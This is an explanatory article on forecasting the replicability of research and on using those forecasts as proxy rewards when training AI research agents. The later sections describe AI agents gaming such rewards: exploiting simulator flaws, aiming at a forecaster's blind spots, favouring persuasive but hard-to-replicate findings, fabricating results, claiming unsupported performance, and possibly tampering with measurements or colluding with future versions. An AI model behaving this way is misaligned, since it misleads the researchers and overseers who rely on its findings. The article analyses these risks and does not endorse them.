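# Using forecasts of replication to reward research before the results are checked

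## Replication and forecasts of it

A replication tests a published claim again with new data. Researchers in the social and behavioural sciences have retested many published results, and about half have held up. Because replications are slow and expensive, researchers have tried to forecast their results. A forecaster (a person, a group, a betting market or a computer model) uses the original study to estimate the probability that its claim will replicate. Some AI systems now design studies, analyse data and report findings. A developer who wants such a research agent to report findings that hold up could reward it when forecasters expect its findings to replicate, before anyone runs a replication.

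Both uses exist because researchers produce findings much faster than anyone checks them. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that promotes open research practices, estimates that yearly publications worldwide rose from just under 4 million in 2000 to over 10 million in 2024, and the number of reviewers has not grown as fast. The center expects that with AI-assisted and fully AI-generated research, the growth of knowledge will be limited by how fast findings can be evaluated rather than how fast they can be produced.

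Monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that researchers post without waiting for a journal), give a sense of how fast research output is growing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the count took eight years to double and then only two to nearly double again. On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped each author at two new submissions a month as a stopgap, but Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions that month. Many of these papers contain mathematics or software rather than experiments on people, so the counts are evidence of output in general but only loose evidence of how many claims need replication.

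### Three ways to check a finding

Researchers long used "reproducibility", "robustness" and "replicability" more or less interchangeably. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) defines each term separately. A 2010 journal article on workplace stress and well-being among German kindergarten teachers can illustrate all three. Suppose, for simplicity, that its claim was "teachers under more stress report lower well-being".

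Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data with the same analysis. An analyst takes the teachers' original answers, reruns the calculation and compares the results with the published numbers. This yields no new information about teachers, but a mismatch points to a coding mistake, a missing file or a misreported figure.

To test robustness, the analyst reanalyzes the original answers using other defensible choices, such as leaving out part-time staff or adjusting for age. If the link between stress and well-being disappears, the claim depended on one way of handling the data.

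Replication requires other teachers, or at least data that the first study did not use. A group of psychologists and social scientists in Bremen tried to replicate the original result but could not, according to Constructor University's *Landmark study finds half of published social science research findings cannot be replicated* (2026). Forecasters try to estimate replicability, which is the chance that a claim passes a stated test of replication.

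### Claims that resolve quickly and claims that do not

A claim resolves when a replication, or another agreed check, settles whether it holds. A forecast probability of, say, 0.7 is then compared with an outcome of 1 or 0. Somebody has to write down the test beforehand. The most common test is whether the replication finds an effect with the same pattern as the original and a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. Other tests give different success rates.

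The result of a replication does not settle whether the original finding is true. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, point out that a single replication can miss a real effect through sampling error, or can differ from the original in some way nobody noticed. Ulrich Kühnen, one of the Bremen researchers, gives the example of a mood experiment that uses a funny video, which people may no longer find funny fifteen years later. A successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may use the same faulty measure. A forecast of replication is therefore a forecast of what one specified test will find.

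Some claims can be checked almost immediately. If a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step. If a programmer claims that some code returns the right answer on a given test, anyone can run the test. Nobody needs a forecast in these cases, because checking the claim takes less work than forecasting the result carefully.

Reproduction has been getting easier. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a language model work through 4,452 "replication packages" from five economics journals. These packages contain the data and code that economists publish with their articles, and despite the name they allow reproduction, not replication. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy doesn't necessarily overturn an article's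 conclusion.

How much this kind of check can cover depends on what the original researchers shared. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on 64 recent articles from a leading psychology journal. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of them from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data.

Computing power helps much less with replicating the study of kindergarten teachers. Someone has to recruit new teachers and collect their answers, or find a suitable independent dataset. The New York Times (2026) reports an extreme case from archaeology. Archaeologists who discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile in 1976 dated it to about 14,500 years ago. Almost 50 years passed before an independent team repeated the work, and in March 2026 that team dated the occupation to between 4,200 and 8,200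 years ago. The original researchers dispute the new date, so the claim is arguably still unresolved. Forecasts are worth having for claims that take this long to check.

### The SCORE program

The largest attempt to build and test such forecasts is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started in 2019. The department uses social science in its planning and wanted to know which results it could rely on. Adam Russell, the program manager who conceived SCORE, envisioned a kind of credit score for science. According to DARPA's page *SCORE*, the program aims to build automated tools that give each claim a "confidence score" at least as reliable as the best methods that use human experts.

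The design had two halves. In one, forecasters judged claims; in the other, researchers replicated some of those claims, so that the outcomes could grade the forecasts. The claims came from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from criminology and economics to psychology and public administration. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes the five forecasting teams, two of which relied on people:

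- repliCATS, at the University of Melbourne, had groups discuss each claim in a structured way and then give their estimates.
- Replication Markets ran prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates, so that the price works as a probability.

The other three teams used machines. Synthetic Markets, led by Pennsylvania State University, filled a prediction market with trading bots. The University of Southern California built a system called MACROSCORE, and the company TwoSix Technologies built one called A+.

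The organisers treated 1,500 of the 3,900 papers as eligible for replication and looked for research teams with the skills and resources to retest them. Each team planned its study, using the original materials where it could get them. Independent reviewers critiqued the plan, as did at least one original author if any agreed to. The team then preregistered the final version by depositing the design and planned analysis in a public archive before starting, which makes it hard to adjust the analysis afterwards to suit the result.

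Teams began replicating 198 papers and finished 164, about 4% of the original sample of 3,900. The organisers had drawn that sample at random from the journals' output, but the matching of papers with teams depended on who was available and what they could afford. Psychology supplied 24% of the sampled papers and 35% of the completed replications. Tyner and colleagues note that expensive studies could plausibly be more replicable than cheap ones, less replicable, or about the same. The results therefore describe only the claims that teams found feasible to retest, which could bias them in either direction.

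Of 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual test. Some papers contributed several claims. If each paper counts once, so that each claim in a paper with three has a weight of one third, the rate is 49.3% of 164 papers. Most of the failures were null results, but for 24 claims the replication found a statistically significant effect contrary to the original pattern.

The effects also shrank. Tyner and colleagues measured them with Pearson's r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one, so small samples are not an obvious explanation. That chance is lower if the true effect is much smaller than the published one, and the shrinkage suggests that it often was. Some shrinkage should be expected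 anyway, because the project retested only positive results, and some of those will have overstated the effect by chance.

SCORE also ran the two cheaper checks, reproduction and robustness. Its researchers tried to reproduce 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74% of them, though they could find data for only 24% of the 600 papers they examined. To test robustness, Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, had at least five analysts reanalyze one claim from each of 100 studies, and 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion. The Center for Open Science reports that the program's different measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so passing a reproduction check is weak evidence that a claim will replicate.

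As for the forecasts, the people called roughly three quarters of outcomes correctly, while none of the three machine methods was consistently effective.

### Grading a forecast

A grade such as "three quarters correct" is crude because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. The Brier score accounts for confidence. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who forecasts 0.5 for every claim always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the natural score to beat. The Center for Open Science wants automated methods to score consistently below 0.20 before it would call them a viable answer to the evaluation problem.

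The squaring has a useful consequence. Say the true chance of replication is q and the forecaster announces p. The expected score is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. Exaggeration therefore worsens the score on average. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 can expect a score of 0.16 from reporting 0.8 and a worse score of 0.20 from reporting 1.

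A Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely forecast probabilities match observed frequencies. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 20% of the claims given 0.2 should replicate. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that do not. A common measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicates got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that does not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. As an example, suppose three people each judge the same ten claims, five of which go on to replicate.

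| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 for all ten | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.8 for five claims, of which four replicate; 0.2 for the other five, of which one replicates | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Cleo | 0.95 for the five that replicate; 0.85 for the five that do not | 0.36 | 1.0 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, since half of the claims she rated 0.5 replicate, but her forecasts don't help in choosing between claims. Ben is calibrated and also discriminates between claims. His AUC is calculated by pairing each of the five replicating claims with each of the five failures. Of the 25 pairs, Ben rated the replicating claim higher in 16, the same in 8 and lower in 1. With ties counted as half, his AUC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.8. Cleo ranks the claims perfectly, but her Brier score is worse than Ana's because she expects about nine in ten to replicate and only half do.

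The Center for Open Science splits the Brier score in a similar way, into three parts, when it analyses the forecasting contest it ran after SCORE. The first is the uncertainty of the task, which equals the replication rate times one minus that rate. It peaks at 0.25 when half of the claims replicate, and it was between 0.247 and 0.249 in the contest's three rounds, so knowing the average replication rate gave entrants almost no help. If 90% of claims replicated, a forecaster could say 0.9 every time and score 0.09 without reading any papers. The second part is a credit for discrimination (the Center calls it "resolution", which is unrelated to a claim resolving), and the third is a penalty for poor calibration. Ben's 0.16 is 0.25 of uncertainty minus 0.09 of credit, with no penalty. Cleo earns the full credit of 0.25 but has a calibration penalty of 0.36.

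### Reward and proxy reward

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, and a program gives each attempt a number called the reward. A training procedure then adjusts the model to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more frequent. Optimisation pressure is how strongly this process pushes the model towards a high score. The procedure uses only the reward, so anything the developer wanted but didn't include in it has no direct influence.

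The outcome that the developer wants is often too slow or expensive to measure at every attempt. The developer can instead reward a proxy, a score that is easier to measure. People also do this to one another. For example, a call centre that wants customers' problems solved may pay its staff by the number of calls they close. This number tracks solved problems fairly well until staff realise they can also close a call by hanging up.

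A research agent should produce findings that hold up when somebody tests them again. SCORE began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and reported replication results for 274 claims in 2026. A training run can use that many rewards very quickly, so replications cannot supply them fast enough. A computer model could produce a forecast within minutes of the finding. Researchers would still replicate some claims to check the forecasts that determined the agent's rewards.

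## How a forecast could serve as a reward

Suppose a research agent reports that text-message reminders lead more patients to keep their appointments, and a forecaster gives this finding a 0.7 chance of replicating. In the simplest version of the proposal, the developer pays the agent a reward of 0.7 straight away. A developer who trains an agent like this relies on an argument with five premises:

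1. Findings resolve too late, or too rarely, for the developer to reward actual replications.
2. Forecasts track replication, so claims with higher forecasts replicate more often.
3. Forecasts still track replication when the findings are the agent's own.
4. Forecasts still track replication after the agent has trained on them.
5. Replicability is a large part of what the developer wants from research.

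If all five are true, an agent that learns to earn high forecasts also learns to do better research, and it can start years before any replication results are available.

### What supports each premise, and what would defeat it

Premise 1, that checking is slow, is easiest to see in medicine. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that the cost of producing a hypothesis is approaching zero while the cost of testing it physically is not. They cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring a new drug to market, and the trials can take a decade. The premise would fail if replication became cheap and fast, which could happen in some fields. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Simulations are a less promising way to speed up checking, because AI agents are good at finding flaws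 in a simulator that let them earn the reward without the real result. Premise 1 is already false for much of mathematics and software, where a computer can check the work.

Forecasters have done clearly better than chance, which supports premise 2. SCORE's human forecasters were right about three quarters of the time. In the second round of the Center for Open Science's forecasting contest for machines, about 78% of the claims with the highest forecasts replicated, against 33% of those with the lowest. A reward doesn't have to be right every time, since training averages over many attempts. It doesn't have to be well calibrated either if the training method only compares attempts at the same task with one another, because a forecaster who is ten points too optimistic about everything then does no harm. The premise would fail if the forecaster couldn't rank new claims. In the contest's third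 round, 7 of the 15 teams failed to beat a constant forecast of 0.5, although the Center for Open Science found that the top-rated claims still replicated about twice as often as the bottom-rated (61% against 29%).

It is uncertain how well the same forecasters would judge an AI system's findings (premise 3). A tiny sample or a p-value just under 0.05 is a warning sign whoever ran the study. The developer can also show the forecaster far more than a journal article contains, including the raw data and every analysis that the agent tried. But an AI system may fail in ways that human authors rarely do. Tomašev and colleagues note that leading models have fabricated experimental results and introduced subtle errors, and a forecaster who learned from human papers may have no way to spot this. Even a modest change in the material seems to make forecasts less accurate. The third-round claims came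 from a project on health behaviour rather than from SCORE, and the most confident forecasts were much too high, though with only 41 claims this could partly be chance.

Premise 4 is harder to support, because the agent adapts to the forecaster. In its favour, developers already train chatbots on scores from a model that predicts human preferences. That model is also imperfect, but the results are still useful, partly because developers limit how far training can move the chatbot from its starting point. They can also retrain the predictor as they go. The premise would be false if the average forecast for the agent's findings rose during training while the share that replicate stayed flat. A developer could only discover this by replicating some of the findings.

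As for premise 5, a finding that disappears when retested is a poor basis for a policy or another study. Replicability is therefore close to a minimum requirement, but an agent could meet it with findings that nobody needed, such as that people who sleep less feel more tired. In *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed*, Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science and helped lead SCORE, told Brown (2026) that replicability is only one part of a finding's credibility and that SCORE used it as a starting point. If the other parts matter a lot, the developer has to reward them separately.

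### Four uses of a forecast

Rewarding an agent is only one thing to do with a forecast, and it is among the riskier ones. Say an agent has produced 100 findings and a laboratory can afford to replicate ten. The forecasts could serve for:

- Ordering. The laboratory uses the forecasts to choose which ten findings to replicate first. A bad forecast wastes a replication or delays one, but real results still decide which findings count as established.
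- Filtering. The developer throws away every finding with a forecast below, say, 0.3. A bad forecast can now destroy a good finding, and nobody notices, because nobody tests what the developer threw away. A filter that removed the bottom-rated claims in the contest's third round would have lost the 29% of them that replicated.
- Advance payment. The developer pays the agent according to the forecast and corrects the payment when the claim resolves. A bad forecast misleads the training until the correction arrives.
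- Final payment. The agent keeps what the forecast earned it, whatever a replication later finds. If the forecaster has a consistent blind spot, training teaches the agent to aim for it.

With ordering and filtering, the agent doesn't have to learn from the forecasts, so it has less opportunity to adapt to them. But filtering can still apply a lot of optimisation pressure without any training. If a developer generates 10,000 reports and keeps the ten with the best forecasts, some of those ten will be there because the forecaster misjudged them.

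SCORE's leaders mainly propose using forecasts for ordering. Nosek told Brown that valid automated indicators could "help us direct attention and resource allocation". The Center for Open Science's *Help Contribute to Assessments of Research Credibility*, which describes a follow-up project, suggests pointing readers to high-confidence claims and spending resources on important but uncertain ones. Adam Russell's idea of a credit score for science was closer to filtering, since he imagined officials basing policies on the claims that scored well. Nosek doesn't think AI forecasting is ready for this, and told The New York Times that it would have to become "a lot more accurate to use on its own".

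Some machine-learning researchers want to go further and use forecasts to train AI systems that generate research ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, propose "proxy reward models" that learn from the results of past research to estimate how well a new idea would work. These models could rank and filter ideas as well as supply the reward in training. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) likewise offers its forecaster as "an idea ranker or a reward model", though the two uses need different evidence. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, call their models "objective verifiers", though they pick the better of two ideas only 77% of the time. That accuracy could be very useful for deciding which experiment to run first, but it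 is little evidence of what happens when an idea generator trains against the forecaster.

The philosopher Lee (2026) argues in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* that a tool for evaluating science can be reliable for one purpose and unreliable for another. Her example is a set of models trained on 96 psychology studies to predict whether a replication succeeds. In the project that supplied those studies, the replicating teams judged 39% of their replications successful, but when analysts pooled the original and new data, 68% of the studies showed a significant effect in the original direction. The models were not trained to predict the pooled result, which is arguably the better test of how much confidence a claim deserves. Their developers nevertheless suggested that the models could improve confidence in findings. Using forecasts to reward research rather than to rank it is a similar change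 of purpose and needs its own evidence.

### Paying in advance and correcting later

Advance payment is an attempt to get a fast reward without giving up the real outcome. The agent first receives the forecast. Each time the forecast changes, the agent receives the difference, and when the claim resolves it receives the difference between the outcome and the last forecast. Here is how that works for a finding that looks promising and then fails:

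| Event | Forecast or outcome | Payment | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports the finding | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| A small follow-up study supports it | 0.75 | +0.15 | 0.75 |
| A full replication fails | 0 | −0.75 | 0 |

The payments add up to 0, which is the outcome. If the replication had succeeded, the last payment would have been +0.25 and the total 1. This works for any forecasts. Write p₀ and p₁ for the two forecasts and y for the outcome, and the total is

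p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) + (y − p₁) = y.

Each forecast appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as in any telescoping sum. An agent therefore gains nothing in the end by fooling the forecaster. Suppose the agent words its report so persuasively that the first forecast is 0.95 instead of 0.60. The payments become 0.95, −0.20 and −0.75, and the total is still 0. Under final payment, the agent would have kept the 0.95.

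The cancellation happens only if the final correction is made. If nobody replicates the claim, the agent keeps the 0.75 it received in advance. If only 4% of claims are replicated, as with the papers in SCORE, a claim that would fail replication and whose last forecast was 0.75 earns an average of 0.72, because the agent keeps 0.75 in 96 cases out of 100 and ends with 0 in the other four. The agent then has a reason to prefer findings that look convincing and are hard to replicate. A developer can counter this by choosing at random which claims to replicate and enlarging the corrections on them.

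Timing matters as well. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (gamma) below 1 for every step of delay. The agent's total from the three payments is then

p₀ + γ(p₁ − p₀) + γ²(y − p₁) = (1 − γ)p₀ + γ(1 − γ)p₁ + γ²y.

With γ = 0.9, the forecasts no longer cancel, and the failed finding is worth about 0.13 to the agent rather than 0. If the agent talks the first forecast up to 0.95, this rises to about 0.16. The developer could set γ to 1, or subtract 0.60/0.9 ≈ 0.67 at the second step instead of 0.60. Neither change helps much if the trained model has come to care mainly about immediate reward, whatever γ the developer chose.

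A replication can also take years, and by then the training run is over and the developer has probably moved on to another model. The developer can still use the −0.75 to train a successor or retrain the forecaster, but it comes too late to change the agent that received the 0.75.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a market for scientific ideas that pays after validation rather than before. AI critics stake credits on which hypotheses will hold up, and these forecasts help decide what laboratories test. The agent that proposed an idea earns royalties only after physical validation, and part of that money is withheld until an independent laboratory repeats the result. This is safer than paying in advance, but it brings back the delay that the forecasts were supposed to remove. For theoretical work that may take decades to earn royalties, they suggest letting investors buy shares in an idea's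 future rewards. The researchers get money immediately, and the investors bear the loss if the idea fails.

### Recursive forecasting

*Recursive forecasting* (Arun, 2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also breaks a distant outcome into a chain of short steps. The scheme is meant for a model that pursues only rewards it will receive soon after answering. Such a model has little incentive to work hard on a question that resolves in three months, and may just write something that looks impressive now.

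In Arun's example, a developer wants to know in August who will win an election in November. In August the model predicts what it will predict in September, in September it predicts what it will predict in October, and in October it forecasts the election result. The developer grades the August answer against the September one, the September answer against the October one, and the October answer against the result, so each grade arrives within a month. If the August model could predict a mistake in the September answer, the September model would have an incentive to avoid it, so in theory the best strategy throughout is to forecast the true result. The final grade has to use the real result, because otherwise the answers could agree with one another and still be wrong.

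Arun compares this to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning that adjusts each estimate towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the current estimate, V(s′) is the next one, r is any reward received in between, and α sets the size of the adjustment. In recursive forecasting, r is 0 until the end and γ is 1, so the bracket reduces to the change in the forecast. If the forecast moves from 0.60 to 0.75, the change is 0.15, which equals the second payment in the table above.

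Despite the resemblance, recursive forecasting rewards the forecaster for accuracy, while rewarding a research agent in advance gives it an incentive to raise the forecast. If the forecast rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the forecaster who said 0.60 loses a little for being too low, whereas an agent rewarded in advance gains 0.15. A developer could combine the two schemes by using recursive forecasts to set the agent's rewards, but Arun specifically warns against this kind of use. He calls the method "pretty fragile to optimization pressure" and expects much less reliable answers if a developer trains another system on the forecasts. That system could learn to tamper with whatever measurement settles the question.

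Some of the post's other warnings also apply to research. A forecast can influence its own outcome, for example if a public election forecast changes how people vote. In science, a low forecast might persuade a laboratory not to attempt a replication, and the claim would then never resolve. The model also has to believe that the developer will base the reward on the later outcome. If it suspects a test, it may go back to writing what looks good today. Arun is less sure whether a model would collude with its own future versions to make the rewards easier to get. The post reports no experiment with the scheme, so it is unclear how much these problems matter in practice.

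### Systems that already learn from predicted success

Two groups have trained AI systems to propose research ideas, using a model's prediction of citations rather than replication as the reward. A paper can gather citations whether or not its findings hold up, so these results are mainly evidence on whether forecasts of an outcome that takes a long time to observe can be used to train such a system at all.

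In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a model called Scientific Judge on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to pick the more cited paper in each pair from the titles and abstracts. The larger version chose correctly for 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training, and for 83.1% of pairs published in 2025, after the period covered by its training data. A smaller version then supplied the reward for a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. Thinker wrote several proposals at a time, Judge compared every pair, and each proposal's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

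Tong and colleagues had three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) vote between Thinker's ideas and those of the same model before training. The larger Thinker won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on papers from later in the year. A generator rewarded by a model that had never been trained on citations still won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons, respectively, so most of the improvement over 50% didn't depend on the citation data. Thinker may have learned in large part to write the kind of proposal that language models favor.

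Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted about 100,000 computer science papers into five bands by citations per year. Their reward model predicted the band from a research goal and an idea. It was right 48.0% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5 and roughly 20% for guessing. They trained the reward model on one half of the papers and the idea generator on the other half, to make it harder for the generator to exploit what the reward model had memorised. Three language models judged whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in a real paper on the same goal. By majority vote, they judged 30.66% of ideas impactful before training, 26.61% after the generator had learned to imitate real papers, and 51.66% after reinforcement learning on predicted citations.

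All three judges preferred the final generator, but GPT-4.1 approved 81.80% of its ideas and GPT-5.1 only 19.90%. One approved idea, for a system that detects fake faces, states that the method achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although it was only a proposal and no experiment supported the statement. A newer idea generator, *TIGER* (2026), has safeguards against this. It rewrites each idea in neutral language before scoring it, so that persuasive wording alone earns no reward, and it penalises proposals that present expected outcomes as established results. However, its main reward comes from a model of one researcher's taste, which is also a judgement rather than an outcome.

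Both groups checked their predictors against real citations, and Tong and colleagues' check is a fair test of forecasting because it used papers from after the training period. Neither group tested its generator against later outcomes, so the only evidence for the generated ideas is the opinion of other language models.

That kind of opinion can be badly wrong. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) gave idea generators only the literature up to a cut-off date, then looked for matching papers from the following 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and acceptance of the papers it matched. A language-model judge found no significant difference between a generator that could search the literature and one that couldn't. When scored against the later papers, the ideas from the generator with search did 2.5 times better. Ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation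 of −0.29). Jiang's method is biased against ideas that nobody happened to pursue, since they get no credit. Carrying out a sample of the ideas would avoid that bias, and Tong and colleagues suggest it as future work.

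## Forecasts by people

Researchers first tested premise 2, that forecasts track replication, by inviting one another to bet. Robin Hanson had proposed betting on science before the large replication projects, in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), where he complained that academics are rewarded for "telling a good story, rather than for being right". Under his alternative, "idea futures", a bank would sell pairs of coupons on a disputed claim for $10 a pair. One coupon pays $10 if the claim turns out to be true, and the other pays $10 if it turns out to be false. The bank takes no risk because exactly one coupon will pay, and people can then trade the coupons separately. If the first coupon trades at $3.20, its price implies a 32% chance that the claim is true.

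Hanson wanted the bets to pay for research as well as measure opinion. His example is Alfred Wegener, who published the theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, about three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. With idea futures, Wegener could have bought coupons on his theory while they were cheap, and he or his children could have sold them as evidence came in and the price rose. He would have earned money from a forecast before the claim resolved, much as a research agent would. But he would have had to stake his own money, and the price would have risen only if other people had staked theirs.

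More than twenty years passed before the first markets on replications. Marginal Revolution's blog post *gambling can save science* (2015) repeats the story of how they started. The economist Anna Dreber mentioned a psychology study that she thought was "cute, but unlikely to be true", and her roommate Thomas Pfeiffer told her about Hanson's paper. They and their colleagues opened the first batch of markets in November 2012.

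### Surveys, markets and structured groups

A survey is the simplest way to collect forecasts. Each forecaster reads a summary of the claim, its main statistics and the plan for the replication, then estimates the probability that the claim will replicate, and the organiser averages the answers. Averaging cancels out some individual mistakes, but it can lose information. Suppose ten people each have a different good reason to doubt a claim, and each says 0.4. The average is 0.4, although somebody who knew all ten reasons would probably give a much lower probability.

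A prediction market on replications works like Hanson's, with contracts that pay one token if the claim replicates. Traders buy when they think the price is too low, which pushes it up, and sell when they think it is too high. They can stake more on claims they feel surer about and learn from each other's trades. The organisers use the closing price as the forecast and later exchange the winnings for money. The price only approximates a shared belief, because traders have limited tokens and some dislike risk.

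Structured groups discuss instead of trading. The repliCATS team uses a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, describe how groups of four to six people worked through each claim:

1. Each member reads the paper and privately gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest one and a best estimate, with reasons.
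2. The platform shows everyone's numbers and reasons under avatars that hide who wrote them, and the group discusses them in a chat.
3. Each member privately revises the three numbers, or leaves them alone.
4. The team combines the revised estimates into one probability with a formula.

Because the first estimates are private, nobody can copy the first person to speak, and the avatars make it harder to defer to a professor. Asking for the low and high values before the best estimate prompts people to think of reasons on both sides. The method also leaves a written record of why people doubted a claim, which a market price doesn't provide.

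### One trade in a market

In an ordinary market, a buyer has to find a seller. That is difficult when only a few dozen people are trading, so replication markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at some price. The usual pricing rule is the logarithmic market scoring rule, one of a family of rules that Hanson introduced in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) to make markets work with few traders. It has a cost function,

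C(x, y) = b·ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)),

where x is the number of "yes" shares sold so far, y is the number of "no" shares, and b controls how far a trade moves the price. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The price of the next small fraction of a yes share is

p = e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)).

If b = 100 and nobody has traded, x and y are both 0 and the price is 0.50. A trader who believes the claim has a 0.70 chance of replicating buys yes shares until the price reaches 0.70, which takes 100·ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 84.7 shares. The trade raises C from 100·ln 2 ≈ 69.3 to about 120.4, so the trader pays 51.1 tokens, or roughly 0.60 a share. If the claim replicates, the shares pay 84.7 tokens and the trader gains 33.6; otherwise the trader loses the 51.1.

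If 0.70 is the true probability, this trade earns 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1 ≈ 8.2 tokens on average. Stopping at 0.60 would earn 6.1 on average, and moving the price to 0.80 would earn 5.4. The trader therefore expects to earn the most by moving the price to the probability they believe, just as a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe.

The gain of 33.6 equals 100·ln(0.70/0.50), which depends only on the prices before and after the trade. If a second trader moves the price from 0.70 to 0.60 and the claim replicates, that trader loses 100·ln(0.70/0.60) ≈ 15.4. The two results add up to 100·ln(0.60/0.50) ≈ 18.2. The 0.70 cancels out, as the intermediate forecasts do in the advance payments to a research agent. However many people trade, the organiser's loss depends only on the opening price, the closing price and the outcome. With an opening price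 of 0.50, the loss cannot exceed b·ln 2, which is 69.3 tokens here. This is why Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, says that consulting a group costs no more than consulting one person.

With b = 10, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.70 costs only 5.1 tokens, so a single trader can shift it by mistake or on purpose. A larger b makes the price steadier but costs the organiser more.

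### How often people are right

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) provides the best early evidence. It pools data from the first four projects to run surveys and markets alongside replications, covering 103 findings from psychology, economics and general social science, with 7,850 trades and 7,380 survey answers. The forecasters, mostly academics, filled in the survey and then traded for about two weeks. If a forecast of 0.5 or more counts as predicting success, the market forecasts were correct for 75 findings (73%) and the average survey forecasts for 68 (66%). Because 51 of the 103 findings replicated, giving the same answer for every finding would have been correct about half the time.

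A conference poster on the same data, Gordon, Viganola and Pfeiffer's *Forecasting Replications with Prediction Markets and Surveys*, gives Brier scores of 0.192 for the market and 0.205 for the survey, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. The poster also shows that forecasters whose answers vary more deserve more attention, because people who can't tell strong claims from weak ones tend to give them all similar probabilities. An average of only the quarter of participants whose answers varied most was right 76% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.181. That is slightly better than the market, but the rule for choosing those participants came from the same data.

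It isn't clear that the market is worth the extra effort. The gap between 75 and 68 correct could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Market prices were closer to the outcomes on average, partly because they were further from 0.5 than the survey averages. But the same people made both sets of forecasts and always took the survey first, so nobody knows how either method would have done alone.

Both methods were too optimistic. The average market price was 0.63, while 49% of the findings replicated. With hindsight, subtracting 0.13 from every price would have lowered the market's Brier score to about 0.175. An even bias like this matters little for ranking. It is more worrying that the market was wrong about a third of the time when it predicted success, but right about 28 of the 31 findings it predicted would fail. Some of the findings that failed to replicate may still be real effects, since two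 of the four projects used samples that could easily miss an effect much smaller than the published one. Still, a developer who rewards an agent for high forecasts is relying on predictions of success, which people get wrong more often than predictions of failure.

Accuracy also varied between projects. The market was right about 18 of 21 findings from *Science* and *Nature*, but only 11 of 18 economics experiments. Eleven of those 18 experiments replicated, so predicting that all 18 would replicate would have been just as accurate.

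SCORE applied human forecasting on a much larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports on 3,000 papers that both Replication Markets and repliCATS assessed. The median AUC was 0.76 for each team, where guessing would give 0.5. Replication Markets gave a probability on the correct side of 0.5 for 73% of claims, and repliCATS did so for 68%.

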